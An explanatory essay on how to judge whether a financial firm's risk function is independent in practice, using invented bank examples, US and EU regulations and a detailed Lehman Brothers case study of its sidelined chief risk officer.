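# Sidelined risk officers: how to tell whether a risk function is independent in practice, from Lehman Brothers to AI developers

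## What a risk officer does, and what independence means on paper and in practice

A risk function is the part of a financial firm whose staff measure the firm's risks, set or monitor limits on them, and challenge the people who take them. Its head is usually called the chief risk officer, or CRO. Regulators in the United States and Europe require large banks to have a risk function and keep it independent of the staff who earn the bank's revenue.

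Several firms had a risk function of this kind and still made the decisions that led them to collapse or lose billions of dollars. JPMorgan Chase had both a CRO and a board risk committee when it lost $6 billion on a trading strategy in 2012, as Jack Milligan pointed out in Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012). Robert Burns, an official at the agency that insures US bank deposits, told Milligan that committees and CROs "by themselves do very little to convince me" that directors are overseeing a bank properly.

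Directors, supervisors, auditors, journalists and employees may not be able to tell from a bank's organisation chart whether its risk function can stop a bad decision. The same problem arises at companies that build advanced AI systems, since some now ask a team of their own staff to judge whether a new model is too dangerous to release.

### Borrowed money

A bank funds itself mostly with borrowed money. Suppose a bank has $10 billion of loans and securities, funded by $300 million from shareholders (its equity) and $9.7 billion from depositors and bondholders. If the bank earns 1% on its assets after funding and running costs, its $100 million profit is a 33% return on the shareholders' money. If the assets lose 3% of their value, the shareholders' money is gone, and any further loss leaves the bank unable to repay everyone it owes. In practice the bank fails sooner, because depositors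 who suspect trouble withdraw their money and force it to sell assets quickly at poor prices.

Suppose this bank is offered a deal with a 95% chance of earning $20 million and a 5% chance of losing $500 million. The bank should turn it down, because it would lose $6 million on average (0.95 × $20 million − 0.05 × $500 million). But the dealmaker who proposes it gets a bonus of 10% of any profit and pays nothing towards a loss, so the deal is worth $1.9 million on average to the dealmaker (0.95 × $2 million).

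The shareholders also gain on average, leaving the bonus aside. They can lose only the $300 million they put in, so their expected gain is 0.95 × $20 million − 0.05 × $300 million = $4 million. The lenders bear the remaining $200 million of a bad outcome and get none of the profit, so they lose $10 million on average. A board that thinks only of its shareholders might therefore approve the deal too, which is one reason governments write rules about risk functions instead of leaving the matter to owners.

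This can happen even when the dealmaker is honest. The deal makes money nineteen times in twenty, and each time the dealmaker collects the bonus and the bank has more evidence of good judgement. Someone who does ten such deals has about a 60% chance of never seeing one fail. Each desk also sees only its own deals, so five desks can each hold a reasonable amount of the same risk without anyone noticing that the bank holds five times as much.

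### The three lines and the tools of the second

Banks get a second opinion on risk from people whose bonuses do not depend on the deal. They usually organize this in three lines. The business (the people who earn revenue by taking risk) manages its own risk, the risk function oversees the business, and internal audit checks both.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, wrote this arrangement into its standards for large banks in 2014. Under those standards, the business includes any unit that earns revenue or cuts costs, and the operations and technology staff who support it. These units remain accountable for the risks they take, and must assess those risks themselves and keep within their limits. The risk function makes its own assessment without relying on theirs, adds up risks across the bank, and designs the bank's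 written framework for controlling them. Internal audit tests whether the other two lines follow the framework and reports in writing to a committee of the board.

The chief risk officer (CRO) is a fairly recent role. James Lam, a consultant who held the post at GE Capital Market Services and Fidelity Investments as early as the 1990s, told the trade news site Banking Dive that the job first covered credit, interest rate and market risk, then expanded to operational risk (fraud, errors, broken systems) in the mid-1990s after some notorious rogue trading cases. Eric Holmquist of the consulting firm Capco told the same site that a CRO's two main duties are to build the bank's system for managing risk and to challenge business leaders effectively when they decide to take risks.

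Much of a risk officer's daily work is reporting. Paul Reynolds, chief risk officer of the Ohio bank Fifth Third in 2012, told Bank Director that he condensed risk data from across the company into a monthly report for the board's risk committee and spoke to the committee's chair every other week or so. William Hartmann, chief risk officer of KeyCorp, said a committee there decided how much risk to accept in each line of business, in measurable terms such as the share of loans in default, and he turned those decisions into controls.

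Hartmann's committee chose the bank's risk appetite, which is the amount the firm says it is prepared to lose. A risk limit is narrower. It is a ceiling on one measured risk, and exceeding it is meant to trigger action. A bank might cap its total lending to one company, its holdings of commercial property, or the loss its models project for a severe recession. Under the OCC's standards, limits should be low enough to make management and the board cut risk before the bank's capital or access to cash are in danger, while the position still looks fine.

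Trading limits often use value at risk, or VaR, an estimate of the loss a portfolio will not exceed on most days. The staff of a desk with a one-day VaR of $20 million at the 95% level expect to lose more than that on 5 trading days in 100, or about a dozen days a year. Formally, VaR at the 95% level is the smallest amount L for which the probability of a loss greater than L is at most 5%.

VaR doesn't measure how much a desk loses on its worst days. Two desks might each lose no more than $20 million on 95 days in 100. On the other five days, the first desk loses $25 million each time, while the second loses $25 million on four and $900 million on the fifth. Both desks have the same VaR. VaR also depends on which past prices the modellers use and how they treat them, so whoever picks the model has some say in whether the desk has broken its limit.

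Escalation means referring a limit breach or a risk officer's objection to someone with more authority, for example from a desk head to the CRO or from the CRO to the board. An override is a senior person's decision to go ahead despite the risk function's objection. Overrides are a normal part of running a bank, because a risk function that always got its way would in effect be running the bank, probably too cautiously to lend much.

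### Formal and effective independence

Formal independence is the independence a risk function has under written rules and organisation charts, such as a reporting line outside the business, access to the board, protection from dismissal and perhaps a power to refuse. An outsider with the right documents can check it in an afternoon.

Effective independence is harder to check and matters more. A risk function has it when four things hold:

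- it learns of the risk while there is still time to act;
- the person who actually decides hears its objection;
- the objection changes the decision, or forces someone senior to override it on the record;
- the people who objected keep their posts.

A chief risk officer (CRO) can lose independence in practice without any change to the organisation chart. A deal team can send its papers the night before signing, too late for a proper review. The CRO can object to a committee that has no say because the chief executive has already settled the matter privately. Sometimes the CRO argues well and loses, and nobody records the objection. The CRO may also win the argument but be pushed out months later under a polite official explanation, which may make the successor less willing to object.

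Such failures come in two kinds, which need different remedies. A firm sidelines its risk function when it keeps the function but removes its influence, by excluding, overriding or replacing its risk officers or by understaffing it. A risk function acquiesces when it has the information and power to object but doesn't use them. More formal power would help a sidelined CRO but not an acquiescent one.

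A risk function can be independent in practice and still be overruled. A CRO who objects, takes the objection to the board, and loses to directors who sign their names to the decision has done the job. If a risk function has never opposed anything the chief executive wanted, an outsider cannot yet know whether it could.

### One deal at two banks

Alder Bank and Birch Bank are invented banks with identical organisation charts. At each, the chief risk officer (CRO) reports to the chief executive and to the board's risk committee, and only the board can remove the CRO. Each board has capped lending to any single company at $1 billion, and each bank has already lent $300 million to the same manufacturer. The manufacturer now asks each bank for a further $1.2 billion to buy a competitor, and offers a fee of 2.5%, or $30 million. The loan would raise the bank's exposure to $1.5 billion, $500 million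 over the limit.

At Alder, the deal team sends the proposal to the risk function three weeks before signing. A credit analyst spots the breach the same day. The CRO raises it at the meeting where the chief executive will decide, and says the bank can lend $700 million, which would bring its exposure exactly to the limit, if other banks lend the remaining $500 million. The chief executive dislikes this because the fee falls to $17.5 million. The CRO offers to ask the risk committee to approve the full amount as an exception, with both views in writing. The chief executive chooses the smaller loan. A year later, the CRO still has the same job and the same pay.

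At Birch, the deal team signs the loan first. The risk function finds it in the month-end data and reports a breach. The head of lending then proposes raising this borrower's limit to $1.6 billion, and a committee of executives agrees in ten minutes, using authority the board delegated to it years earlier. The CRO, who sits on the committee, has objected by email, but nobody attaches the email to the minutes. The next report to the board shows $1.5 billion against a limit of $1.6 billion, 94% used and marked green. At year end the CRO moves to a "strategic advisory" role, and a former colleague of the head of lending becomes CRO.

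Eighteen months on, the manufacturer fails, and its lenders recover 60 cents on the dollar. Alder loses $400 million and Birch $600 million.

The loss is the least useful evidence for judging the two risk functions. If the manufacturer had repaid, Birch would have been $12.5 million better off in fees alone and its executives would have remembered the CRO as an obstacle, but its risk function would have been just as powerless. And if Alder's risk committee had approved the whole $1.2 billion with its reasons on file, Alder would have lost the same $600 million as Birch despite having an effective risk function. The differences between the two banks were visible long before the failure in the date on which the risk function first saw the proposal, the minutes, the history of the limit, and the reason the old CRO left. None of this appears on the chart, and a director at Birch who reads only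 the board papers has no reason to ask about it.

### What the rules promise and what they leave open

Rule 15c3-4 is the oldest and thinnest of the main rules. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities firms, issued it in 1998, and its current text is in the eCFR's *Internal risk management control systems for OTC derivatives dealers*. (OTC, or over-the-counter, derivatives are contracts that two parties negotiate privately, outside an exchange.) The SEC's list of firms that must comply, in the Federal Register's *30-Day Notice*, also includes brokers that calculate their capital under a special method known as Appendix E. The rule applied to Lehman Brothers.

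The Basel Committee, a forum of banking supervisors from many countries, published its *Corporate governance principles for banks* (2015) after the financial crisis and still marks them as current. Principle 6, as reproduced in Better Regulation's *Principle 6* (2015), says a bank should have an independent risk function under a chief risk officer (CRO) "with sufficient stature, independence, resources and access to the board". The principles are not directly binding. The Financial Stability Institute's summary, *Corporate Governance Principles for Banks* (2023), notes that national authorities apply them as they see fit.

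The Federal Reserve's rules for the parent companies of large US banks are binding. The CRO must report directly to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee, and the CRO's pay must be consistent with an objective assessment of risk (Code of Federal Regulations, 2023). A neighbouring section requires the committee to be independent, to have no other duties, and to review the CRO's reports at least quarterly (Code of Federal Regulations, 2023). At companies with $100 billion or more of assets, the CRO must also have managed risk at large, complex financial firms, according to Chambers' *Banking Regulation 2025* (2025), a guide for lawyers.

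In the European Union, Article 76(5) of Directive 2013/36/EU, as adopted in 2013, bars a bank from removing its head of risk without prior approval from the management body in its supervisory function. That body is the supervisory board or, where there is a single board, its non-executive members. Executives therefore cannot, on their own, remove a head of risk who objects to their decisions.

The OCC's 2014 standards are the most detailed of the set, and the table gives them three rows.

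| Provision | What it promises | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 15c3-4, reporting line | A risk control unit that reports directly to senior management and is independent of the trading units | Whether the unit can reach the board, who may dismiss its head, whether it can refuse a trade |
| SEC Rule 15c3-4, exceeded guidelines | Written guidelines on the appropriate response by management | Which response is appropriate; raising the guideline could count |
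| Basel Principle 6 | Sufficient stature, independence, resources and board access | How much is sufficient, and who judges |
| Federal Reserve, dual reporting | A CRO who answers to the chief executive and the risk committee | Who prevails when the two disagree; who may remove the CRO |
| Federal Reserve, pay | Pay consistent with objective assessment | Who decides whether a given bonus passes |
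| EU Article 76(5) | No removal without approval from the supervisory side of the board | Every pressure short of removal: budget, staff, invitations to meetings |
| OCC, the post | Unrestricted access to the board, which approves the CRO's appointment, removal and pay | Whether the directors will back the CRO against a chief executive they like |
| OCC, disagreement | The risk function tells the board when its view of risk differs significantly from the chief executive's | Who decides what is significant; what, if anything, the board must then do |
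| OCC, broken limits | A written account of how the bank resolves each breach, and consequences for those responsible | Whether "resolved" means less risk or a higher limit |

The SEC's rule requires written guidelines on risk management by people "independent from or senior to" the trading units. The head of trading is senior to the traders and so could qualify under that clause alone. The rule also requires an independent unit, which prevents the worst reading. But that unit may report to the same executives who want the trade, and the rule does not give it a way to bypass them.

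Dual reporting solves part of that problem because the CRO also reports to the risk committee. But the committee may see the CRO only four times a year, while the chief executive sees the CRO daily and can shape what the committee receives. To address this, Lam, who chaired the risk committee at E*Trade Bank, sought a written rule that the chief executive could not hire or fire the CRO or change the CRO's pay without the committee's approval. The OCC's standards contain the same protection.

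Those standards come closest to effective independence. They cover hearing and survival well, and the duty to report a disagreement with the chief executive is the only provision in the table that allows for cases where the chief executive might be the problem. They cover learning less well. A bank must gather and report its risk data in a timely manner, but that would not have stopped Birch from signing first. They also do not ensure that the risk function can change a decision, because directors "may rely on" its reports when they question or oppose management but may also read them and do nothing. Birch could have complied with nearly every provision in the table if its lawyers had described the new limit as the resolution of the breach and its directors had approved the CRO's move to the advisory role.

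### Looser rules in 2025 and 2026

The most demanding of these rules in the United States is now the most at risk of being weakened or rescinded. On 30 December 2025 the OCC proposed raising the asset threshold for its standards from $50 billion to $700 billion (Federal Register, 2025). This would cut the number of banks covered from 38 to eight, or from 31 to five if affiliated banks are counted as one organisation. The OCC also asked whether to rescind the standards altogether, whether to drop or refine the passage on directors challenging management, and whether to clarify that a board may rely on risk assessments that the business itself prepares.

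The OCC argues that the standards are extremely prescriptive, cost a lot, and pull boards towards paperwork. It estimates the compliance time at 3,776 hours a year for each organisation it would release, but expects a bigger saving from staff cuts. In its most plausible scenario, the released banks cut staff by 10%, except for the three largest, which make no change, for total savings of about $67 million a year. It expects the cuts to fall on duplicated work, reasoning that banks may have built redundant risk processes "across lines of defense". Some of that duplication may well be waste, but a second line repeats some of the first line's work on purpose, to give the bank a second opinion, and a cost-cutter could easily mistake this for waste.

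The OCC considered whether released banks might spend too little on controlling risk, and judged the danger low because the proposal leaves its supervision unchanged. This is hard to reconcile with another passage in the same document, where the OCC says it will no longer focus on assessing released banks' governance against prescriptive standards and will move examiners to larger institutions.

The proposal was still not final on 25 September 2026, according to *OCC Heightened Standards (12 CFR Part 30, Appendix D)* (2026), a summary by the compliance vendor The Art of Service. The OCC's text still had the $50 billion threshold in late August. A smaller change took effect on 9 June 2026, when the standards stopped covering reputation risk. The Federal Reserve's dual reporting line has survived so far, and its wording was unchanged in a February 2026 copy of the Code of Federal Regulations.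 The June 2026 version of the eCFR's *Applicability* keeps $100 billion as the threshold for the fuller set of risk committee rules.

Another change may matter more, because it affects what an examiner can do about a weak risk function. On 27 August 2026 the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) finalized a rule on when examiners may issue a Matter Requiring Attention, a formal demand that a bank fix something. As the National Law Review's *OCC and FDIC Finalize Rules to Refocus Bank Supervision* (2026) explains, an examiner now needs either a violation of banking law or an imprudent practice that could reasonably be expected to do the bank material financial harm or put the deposit insurance fund at material risk. Lesser weaknesses in policy become "supervisory observations", which the bank may ignore and need not show its board. Financial harm here covers capital, asset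 quality, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to markets, which are all the components of the standard bank rating except management, as Mondaq's *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency And Consistency* (2026) points out.

Supporters of the change have a serious argument. Jeremy Newell, whose testimony the OCC cites in its proposal, told a congressional hearing on the 2023 bank failures that supervisors had come to examine processes and governance structures instead of the underlying financial risks. If examiners were mostly confirming that banks had the right committees and policies, they were measuring formal independence, and ending those checks loses less than it first appears.

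Birch Bank's loan shows no financial harm for the first eighteen months. During that time, an examiner who noticed the raised limit and the CRO's departure would have to argue that these could reasonably be expected to cause material harm, even though the bank's figures all look healthy. The new standard permits that argument but makes it harder. This is a problem because a sidelined risk function shows up in a bank's conduct well before it shows up in earnings.

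### Veto or influence

No provision in the table gives the CRO the power to stop a deal, and practitioners disagree about whether a CRO should have it. Banking Dive reported in 2024 that the industry had once seen the CRO as having a veto but had since reconsidered. Holmquist told the site that the CRO "should lead by influence, not by authority". He said that as CRO of Customers Bank he had built up enough credibility to tell managers when a plan did not fit the bank's strategy or risk appetite, and they would reply that they had been reaching the same conclusion.

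There is a good argument for having the CRO rely on influence rather than a veto. A veto shifts responsibility from dealmakers to the CRO. A dealmaker who knows that the CRO will block anything too dangerous has less reason to ask whether a deal is too dangerous, and once the CRO has let a deal through, the CRO owns some of the blame for it. That blurs the boundary between the first and second lines. A veto also tends to bring the CRO in at the end, when the terms are fixed and the CRO can only say yes or no. Ellen Yaffe of the recruitment firm Russell Reynolds told Banking Dive that the CRO has to be at the table "right from the beginning", when the CRO can still influence the terms.

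But influence depends on the listener, and Holmquist's story is about managers who already half agreed with him. Gale Simons-Poole, CRO of the lender BHG Financial, acknowledged that a CRO who dissents will not always win, but thought dissent worthwhile because it made everyone think more broadly. That is probably enough for most decisions, but not when a chief executive has made up his mind and staked his reputation on the deal, and those are the decisions that ruin firms. Lam also wants CROs to shape managers' own choices, but he evidently did not think influence was enough, because he put the CRO's protection at E*Trade in writing.

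The third part of effective independence sits between the two camps. A CRO with no veto can still have the right to send a disagreement to the board in writing, so that going ahead requires someone to sign. The decision stays with the people accountable for it, and they lose the option of not having known. Whether that is as good as a veto turns on the board. With directors who read and ask questions, it may be better, for the reasons Holmquist's side gives. If the directors defer to the chief executive, it produces a clear paper trail and the same loss. (A veto has its own weak point, since the CRO has to be willing to use it, and some of the failures since these rules came in were failures of will.)

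An outsider can learn little about which kind of bank this is from the number of recorded objections. An influential risk function leaves few because deals change before anyone needs to object, and a powerless one leaves few as well. It is better to compare the terms of large deals before and after the risk function reviewed them. At a bank like Holmquist's, the loan got smaller or the collateral got better between the two drafts, while at Birch there is only one draft.

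## Trace one objection to its end: Lehman Brothers

Lehman Brothers, a New York investment bank, filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008, three months after it reported its first loss since becoming a public company in 1994. The bankruptcy court appointed an examiner, Anton Valukas, to find out why the bank had failed and whether anyone might be liable. The nine-volume *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (2010) draws on interviews with more than 250 people and on internal emails, policy manuals and draft calculations.

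With that much evidence, an outsider can pick one objection at Lehman and trace who raised it, what that person wanted instead, who decided, and what happened afterwards to the risk and to the person who objected. A director or supervisor should do the same while a firm is still operating. The Lehman case suggests asking of any risk function whether an objection reaches the person who decides, and whether a broken limit leads to less risk or to a higher limit.

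Madelyn Antoncic, Lehman's chief risk officer from 2004 to 2007 and an economist with a strong reputation for technical skill, objected to parts of a new strategy. Until 2006 Lehman had mostly been in what its executives called the moving business. It made or bought mortgages and other loans, packaged them, and sold them on. In 2006 the executives decided to do more "storage", which meant keeping assets for longer with Lehman's own money. They wanted to grow in commercial property, private equity, and leveraged loans, which are loans to companies that carry a lot of debt, often because a private equity firm is buying them. All of these assets are hard to sell quickly. By one measure, Lehman's less liquid assets doubled from $86.9 billion at the end of 2006 to $174.6 billion in early 2008.

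### A strong risk function on paper

By 2008 Lehman had about 450 risk professionals, with staff in each of its trading centres. Its market risk managers sat on the trading floors they covered. People in the industry widely regarded the risk function as among the best. The documents Valukas cites for this include a New York Fed assessment from May 2008, four months before the bankruptcy.

Lehman's main measure of risk was its risk appetite, the most the firm could lose in a year from market moves, defaults by trading partners and one-off events while still paying its staff adequately and earning a minimum return for shareholders. Every day, staff calculated how much of the appetite Lehman's positions used up. Lehman limited that usage for business lines, divisions and the whole firm. Managers had some freedom to adjust the business-line and division limits, but the firm-wide limit was supposed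 to be the strictest.

Outsiders took the firm-wide limit seriously. In a 2005 review, which it sent to Lehman for approval, the SEC described the limit as "a binding constraint on risk-taking" that Lehman was never meant to exceed. Analysts at the rating agency Moody's thought the framework was more formal and complete than most in the industry. Lehman's policy manual called for "zero tolerance" of intentional breaches, and anyone who flagrantly broke a limit could lose their job.

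Under the manual, a division that broke its limit could agree with the risk function to let the excess stand for a while, revise the limit, or cut the risk. The first two options left the risk unchanged. A breach of the firm-wide limit needed approval from the Executive Committee, made up of Lehman's most senior managers, but the manual gave no guidance on what the committee should do next.

The reporting line was weak too. Antoncic, the CRO, reported to David Goldfarb, whose title was Global Head of Strategic Partnerships, Principal Investing, and Risk. Principal investing means investing the firm's own money, so her boss was also responsible for an activity she had to challenge. In a March 2006 presentation, Goldfarb said Lehman had been "pedal to the metal in growth mode" for two years and planned to continue. The SEC's Rule 15c3-4 required only that the risk unit report directly to senior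 management, which included Goldfarb.

### Two objections in late 2006

Lehman's single-transaction limit set two caps on any one leveraged loan. One was on the size of the loan, and the other, initially $150 million, was on its modelled loss at the 99.5% level. Lehman had agreed the size cap informally with the rating agencies, and told outsiders that the Executive Committee would make exceptions only in rare circumstances.

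The size cap depended on Lehman's capital, which was smaller than its competitors', so Lehman had to turn down some big deals or take a smaller part in them. In late 2006 management decided to stop enforcing the cap. Antoncic thought the firm should keep to it, partly because the terms of these loans increasingly favoured the private equity firms over the lenders. Alex Kirk, who was primarily responsible for the leveraged loan business, agreed with her. Richard Fuld, the chief executive, Joseph Gregory, the president, and Hugh McGee, the head of investment banking, overruled them.

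This objection reached the people who decided. They rejected it because they believed that each dollar earned on such a loan would later bring in five more from the same clients. Kirk supported the limit even though it held back the business he ran, so an outsider who expects every dispute to set risk officers against dealmakers would have missed this one.

Antoncic also objected to the firm-wide risk appetite limit that senior managers wanted for 2007, which was much higher than the 2006 limit of $2.3 billion. She argued for $2.6 or $2.7 billion. She, Goldfarb and Christopher O'Meara, then the chief financial officer, discussed the limit by email on 2 November 2006. The final limit was $3.3 billion, which Valukas describes as apparently a compromise with other senior managers.

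The CRO's figure wasn't especially cautious. Goldfarb's aggressive plan of March 2006 projected that Lehman's risk appetite would grow by 15% a year. Adding 15% to $2.3 billion gives about $2.65 billion, the middle of the range she proposed. Lehman overruled her and adopted a limit 43% higher than the old one.

In January 2007 the board learned of the large increase, and the directors agreed that Lehman needed to take more risk to compete. Valukas's account of that meeting does not mention Antoncic's lower figure. If nobody told the directors about it, they accepted a limit without knowing that their CRO thought it at least $600 million too high. The duty in the OCC's later standards to report such disagreements to the board is meant for situations like this, where a compromise between executives leaves the board nothing to decide.

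### How Lehman arrived at $3.3 billion

The finance department calculated the firm-wide limit, with some input from the risk function. Staff started with budgeted revenue and subtracted an allowance for a fall in client business in a bad year. They worked out the least revenue Lehman would need to cover its costs, pay its staff and earn the minimum return. The difference between the two figures was the amount Lehman could afford to lose by taking risks.

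Duff & Phelps, the examiner's financial advisers, published enough of the inputs to rebuild the 2007 sum approximately:

- Lehman expected to have $17.4 billion of common equity and wanted to earn at least 10% on it, which takes about $2.6 billion of profit before tax and preferred dividends.
- In a bad year, pay would fall from a budgeted $9.6 billion to about $7.6 billion, and other costs from $3.4 billion to about $2.8 billion.
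- Lehman therefore needed revenue of about $13.0 billion, and had budgeted $19.65 billion, a gap of about $6.7 billion.
- The allowance for lost client business must have been about $3.4 billion, which leaves a limit of about $3.3 billion.

Nearly every line in that sum is a judgement, and small changes can move the result a long way. Between November 2006 and January 2007 staff tried several methods and kept recommending a limit close to $3.3 billion. One version, which tested Lehman's ability to keep pay at 55% of revenue, gave a substantially lower limit, and somebody stamped it "unacceptable result". On 11 January 2007, at Antoncic's request, a member of staff prepared two more versions. One gave $3.8 billion, and the other gave $2.97 billion after deducting $300 million as a precaution against market conditions and further investments. The version that went to the board on 30 January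 was the second calculation without that deduction.

A director should ask about this pattern, because a limit that stays the same while the method changes probably doesn't come from the method. The pattern doesn't prove that anyone chose the limit first and worked backwards to justify it.

More strangely, Lehman's staff assumed in the 2007 calculation that income from principal and proprietary investments would arrive in full even in a downturn, whereas the year before they had apparently assumed that none of it would. Each dollar Lehman planned to make from its riskiest investments therefore raised its risk limit by a dollar. In the 2008 budget this income came to nearly $2 billion.

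For 2008 Lehman raised the limit again, to $4.0 billion. Duff & Phelps recalculated it with the 2007 method and got $2.457 billion, so the actual limit was 63% higher. The table gives their estimate of the effect of each change to the method by itself. The changes interact, so the figures do not add up exactly to the difference.

| Change of method for 2008 | Effect on the limit |
|---|---|
| Minimum return measured on tangible equity, a smaller base than total equity | About $649 million higher |
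| Smaller assumed falls in revenue in a bad year, including 15% instead of 20% for client business | About $676 million higher |
| A new calculation of pay in a bad year, with larger savings overall | About $603 million higher |
| Smaller assumed savings on fixed costs other than pay | About $236 million lower |

Lehman's managers have a partial defence. Under the 2007 method, more equity led to a lower limit, because the firm had to earn a return on more money. But equity absorbs losses, so a firm with more of it can usually bear more risk. Lehman expected its average common equity to rise from $17.4 billion in 2007 to $20.8 billion in 2008. A limit that rose in the same proportion would have been about $3.9 billion, close to the one Lehman chose.

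That defence would be more convincing if Lehman had changed the method openly, for that reason, in a year when it was within its limit. Lehman had already been over the old limit for months when it set the one for 2008.

### Archstone and the moving limit

In May 2007 Lehman committed to buying Archstone-Smith, a large owner of apartment buildings. The riskiest part of its commitment was $2.3 billion of bridge equity, an ownership stake that a bank buys and hopes to resell quickly to other investors.

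Lehman's single-transaction limit did not cover the Archstone deal because the firm applied it only to leveraged loans, although some of its risk managers had argued for including commercial property deals. The firm-wide limit did apply, but between May and August 2007 Lehman left the Archstone stake out when it calculated how much of its risk appetite it was using. According to Valukas, it would have been immediately apparent that Lehman was over its limit if management had included the stake promptly.

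Once Lehman did count Archstone, it remained over the limit for several more months. It did not make aggressive cuts to its holdings. It raised the limit to make room for the deal, and then came the further increase for 2008. Between December 2006 and December 2007 Lehman raised the firm-wide limit three times, from $2.3 billion to $4.0 billion, an increase of 74% in a year. (Duff & Phelps treat $3.3 billion as the limit for the whole of 2007, which passes over the increase for Archstone.)

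Each increase in the limit made the reported excess smaller without anyone selling any buildings or loans. Lehman's managers raised the limit for the whole firm after it had been exceeded, as the committee at the invented Birch Bank did for one manufacturer.

Lehman also had concentration limits, meant to keep it from putting too much into one line of business or one client. It exceeded them by 70% in commercial property and by 100% in leveraged loans.

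Lehman handled its balance sheet limits, which capped the assets each division could hold, in much the same way. The fixed income division, which included commercial property, broke its limit in every quarter of 2007. In June its managers lobbied O'Meara, the chief financial officer, for a higher limit, and the firm raised it by $8 billion. The firm added another $10 billion for the last quarter, but the division still finished the year about $13 billion over the new limit. To make these overruns look smaller, Lehman also used transactions known as Repo 105, which temporarily took assets off its balance sheet just before a reporting period ended.

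These were the only limits that carried a financial penalty. A business that exceeded them was supposed to lose $5 million for every $1 billion of excess, a rate later cut to $2.5 million. At those rates, a $13 billion overrun would have cost between $32.5 million and $65 million, at a firm that had budgeted $19.65 billion in revenue for the year. Roger Nagioff, who took over the division in 2007, told Valukas that nobody had imposed any penalty before he arrived.

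### The losses that stress tests left out

A stress test is an estimate of what a firm would lose in a specific disaster, such as a repeat of the 1987 stock market crash. Lehman ran 13 or 14 scenarios every month and reported the results to the SEC. The tests did not include Lehman's commercial property or private equity investments. Until late 2007 they also left out leveraged loans that Lehman had promised but not yet made, apparently by mistake.

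The exclusion was reasonable when Lehman designed the tests in about 2005. The tests covered things that trade every day, such as stocks and bonds, and Lehman then owned little else. The exclusion became a serious problem when the firm began buying assets to hold, because the tests left out the assets it was buying most eagerly. Risk managers discussed adding them at various points in 2006 and 2007. In February 2007 a draft internal audit report advised the firm to deal with the main risks in its portfolio, including concentration and assets that are hard to sell. Lehman took no significant steps to include its private equity positions in the tests until 2008.

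According to documents dated June 2008, the risk staff then ran experimental tests on the whole portfolio. One showed a possible loss of $9.4 billion, of which $7.4 billion came from the property and private equity positions that the regular tests left out. Another showed a possible loss of $13.4 billion, with $10.9 billion from those positions. In both cases, the regular tests missed roughly four-fifths of the possible loss. The larger loss would have wiped out nearly two-thirds of the $20.8 billion in average common equity that Lehman had expected for that year.

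Lehman had bought the assets long before its risk staff produced these results, the most alarming numbers at the firm, and nobody showed them to senior management. It is hard to say that the risk function was merely ignored by that point, since its own staff did not report what they had found. The function had lost influence and, in this instance, also failed to use the influence it still had.

In January 2008, materials for the board's Finance and Risk Committee disclosed that the tests excluded property and private equity. None of the directors whom Valukas asked remembered noticing the disclosure. Some told him they thought the exclusion was reasonable, but one, John Macomber, said he would have wanted to know if it was material.

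### What happened to Antoncic

By early 2007 Antoncic had powerful opponents and few senior colleagues in the risk function. The post of global head of market risk became vacant in late 2006, when Paul Shotton moved to another job in the risk function, and stayed vacant throughout 2007 and 2008. The post of global head of credit risk was vacant from August 2006 until June 2007. Both posts were therefore vacant when Lehman committed itself to Archstone.

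She could have raised the matter at the Risk Committee, which consisted of the Executive Committee, the CRO and the chief financial officer. Valukas concluded that the full committee met irregularly, if at all, after early 2007. Several members could not remember serving on it, or even that it existed. Goldfarb recalled a lively committee that kept no minutes because it was for discussion, not decisions. Antoncic said that its meetings were often cancelled and that she could not attend all of them. She also said that in 2007 Gregory cut the members' briefing papers to a single page and made it clear that the businesses would make the risk decisions from then on. That page gave the firm's risk usage but not its limits, which senior managers received in a separate daily email.

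In September 2007 Lehman announced that O'Meara would replace Antoncic as head of risk from 1 December. She moved to a newly created job, Global Head of Financial Market Policy Relations. O'Meara had been chief financial officer since 2004 and had no background in risk management. He spent the autumn learning the new job while handing over his old one to Erin Callan, who did not have the usual background for a chief financial officer. Shotton thought that Lehman effectively had no chief risk manager during those months, when the firm was already over its limits.

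Lehman's risk function became more independent on paper when O'Meara replaced Antoncic. Antoncic had reported to Goldfarb, while O'Meara reported directly to the chief executive and to two other senior executives. An outsider who checked only formal independence would have seen an improvement in the same months in which Lehman lost the person who had argued for lower limits.

People usually say that Lehman pushed Antoncic out for objecting, and some add that executives kept her out of meetings or told her to leave the room. The evidence for these claims varies, so they need to be considered separately.

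Lehman certainly replaced her. The claim that it did so because she opposed the build-up of risky investments goes back to press reports from before the bankruptcy. Valukas cites one of these, a Bloomberg article by Yalman Onaran from 22 July 2008, as a reason for investigating, but does not adopt the claim as a finding.

Her own account, which she gave to Valukas in three interviews in 2009, is milder. She said she believed she was being marginalized from early 2007, and that she did not fully take part in some later risk decisions, particularly Archstone. Fuld and Gregory denied it. All three had reputations to protect, so the best evidence is her personnel file, which managers wrote before anyone was thinking about blame. The business heads who reviewed her were satisfied until 2007, when some became more critical, partly because she was more averse to risk than they were.

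In Valukas's account of Antoncic's interviews, nobody tells her to leave a room. The staff of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the causes of the crisis, also interviewed her, and the recording is public (*FCIC staff audiotape of interview with Madelyn Antoncic, Lehman Brothers*). Anyone who wants to rely on the stronger versions of the story should check them against the recording first. Even without them, there is a good case that Lehman sidelined its CRO. She lost two arguments, her reviews got worse for reasons connected with her job, she says she missed the decision that mattered most, and within a year of the first defeat she had another post.

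Others in the risk function saw the same problem. Vincent DiMassimo, whom Lehman hired as head of credit risk in June 2007, told O'Meara in an email two weeks before the bankruptcy that the function "lacked sufficient authority within the Firm" and that the business dominated decisions. He had the benefit of hindsight, but he was criticizing his own department to his own boss.

### The case for Lehman's managers

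Antoncic herself told Valukas that the firm-wide limit was not "written in stone", and that an excess was acceptable if it came from a rise in volatility. This is sensible, because the same holdings produce a higher risk figure when prices swing more widely, so a firm can exceed its limit without buying anything. Selling at once might mean selling at the worst moment.

Others at Lehman held a range of views on the limit. Thomas Cruikshank, a director, and Joe Li, an employee, called it a guideline. O'Meara and a senior risk manager, Jeffrey Goodman, said that Lehman had set it below what the firm could bear. Kentaro Umezaki, from the fixed income division, said the only permissible response to a breach was to cut risk immediately. Shotton called it a hard limit, but thought that Lehman could cure a breach by raising it.

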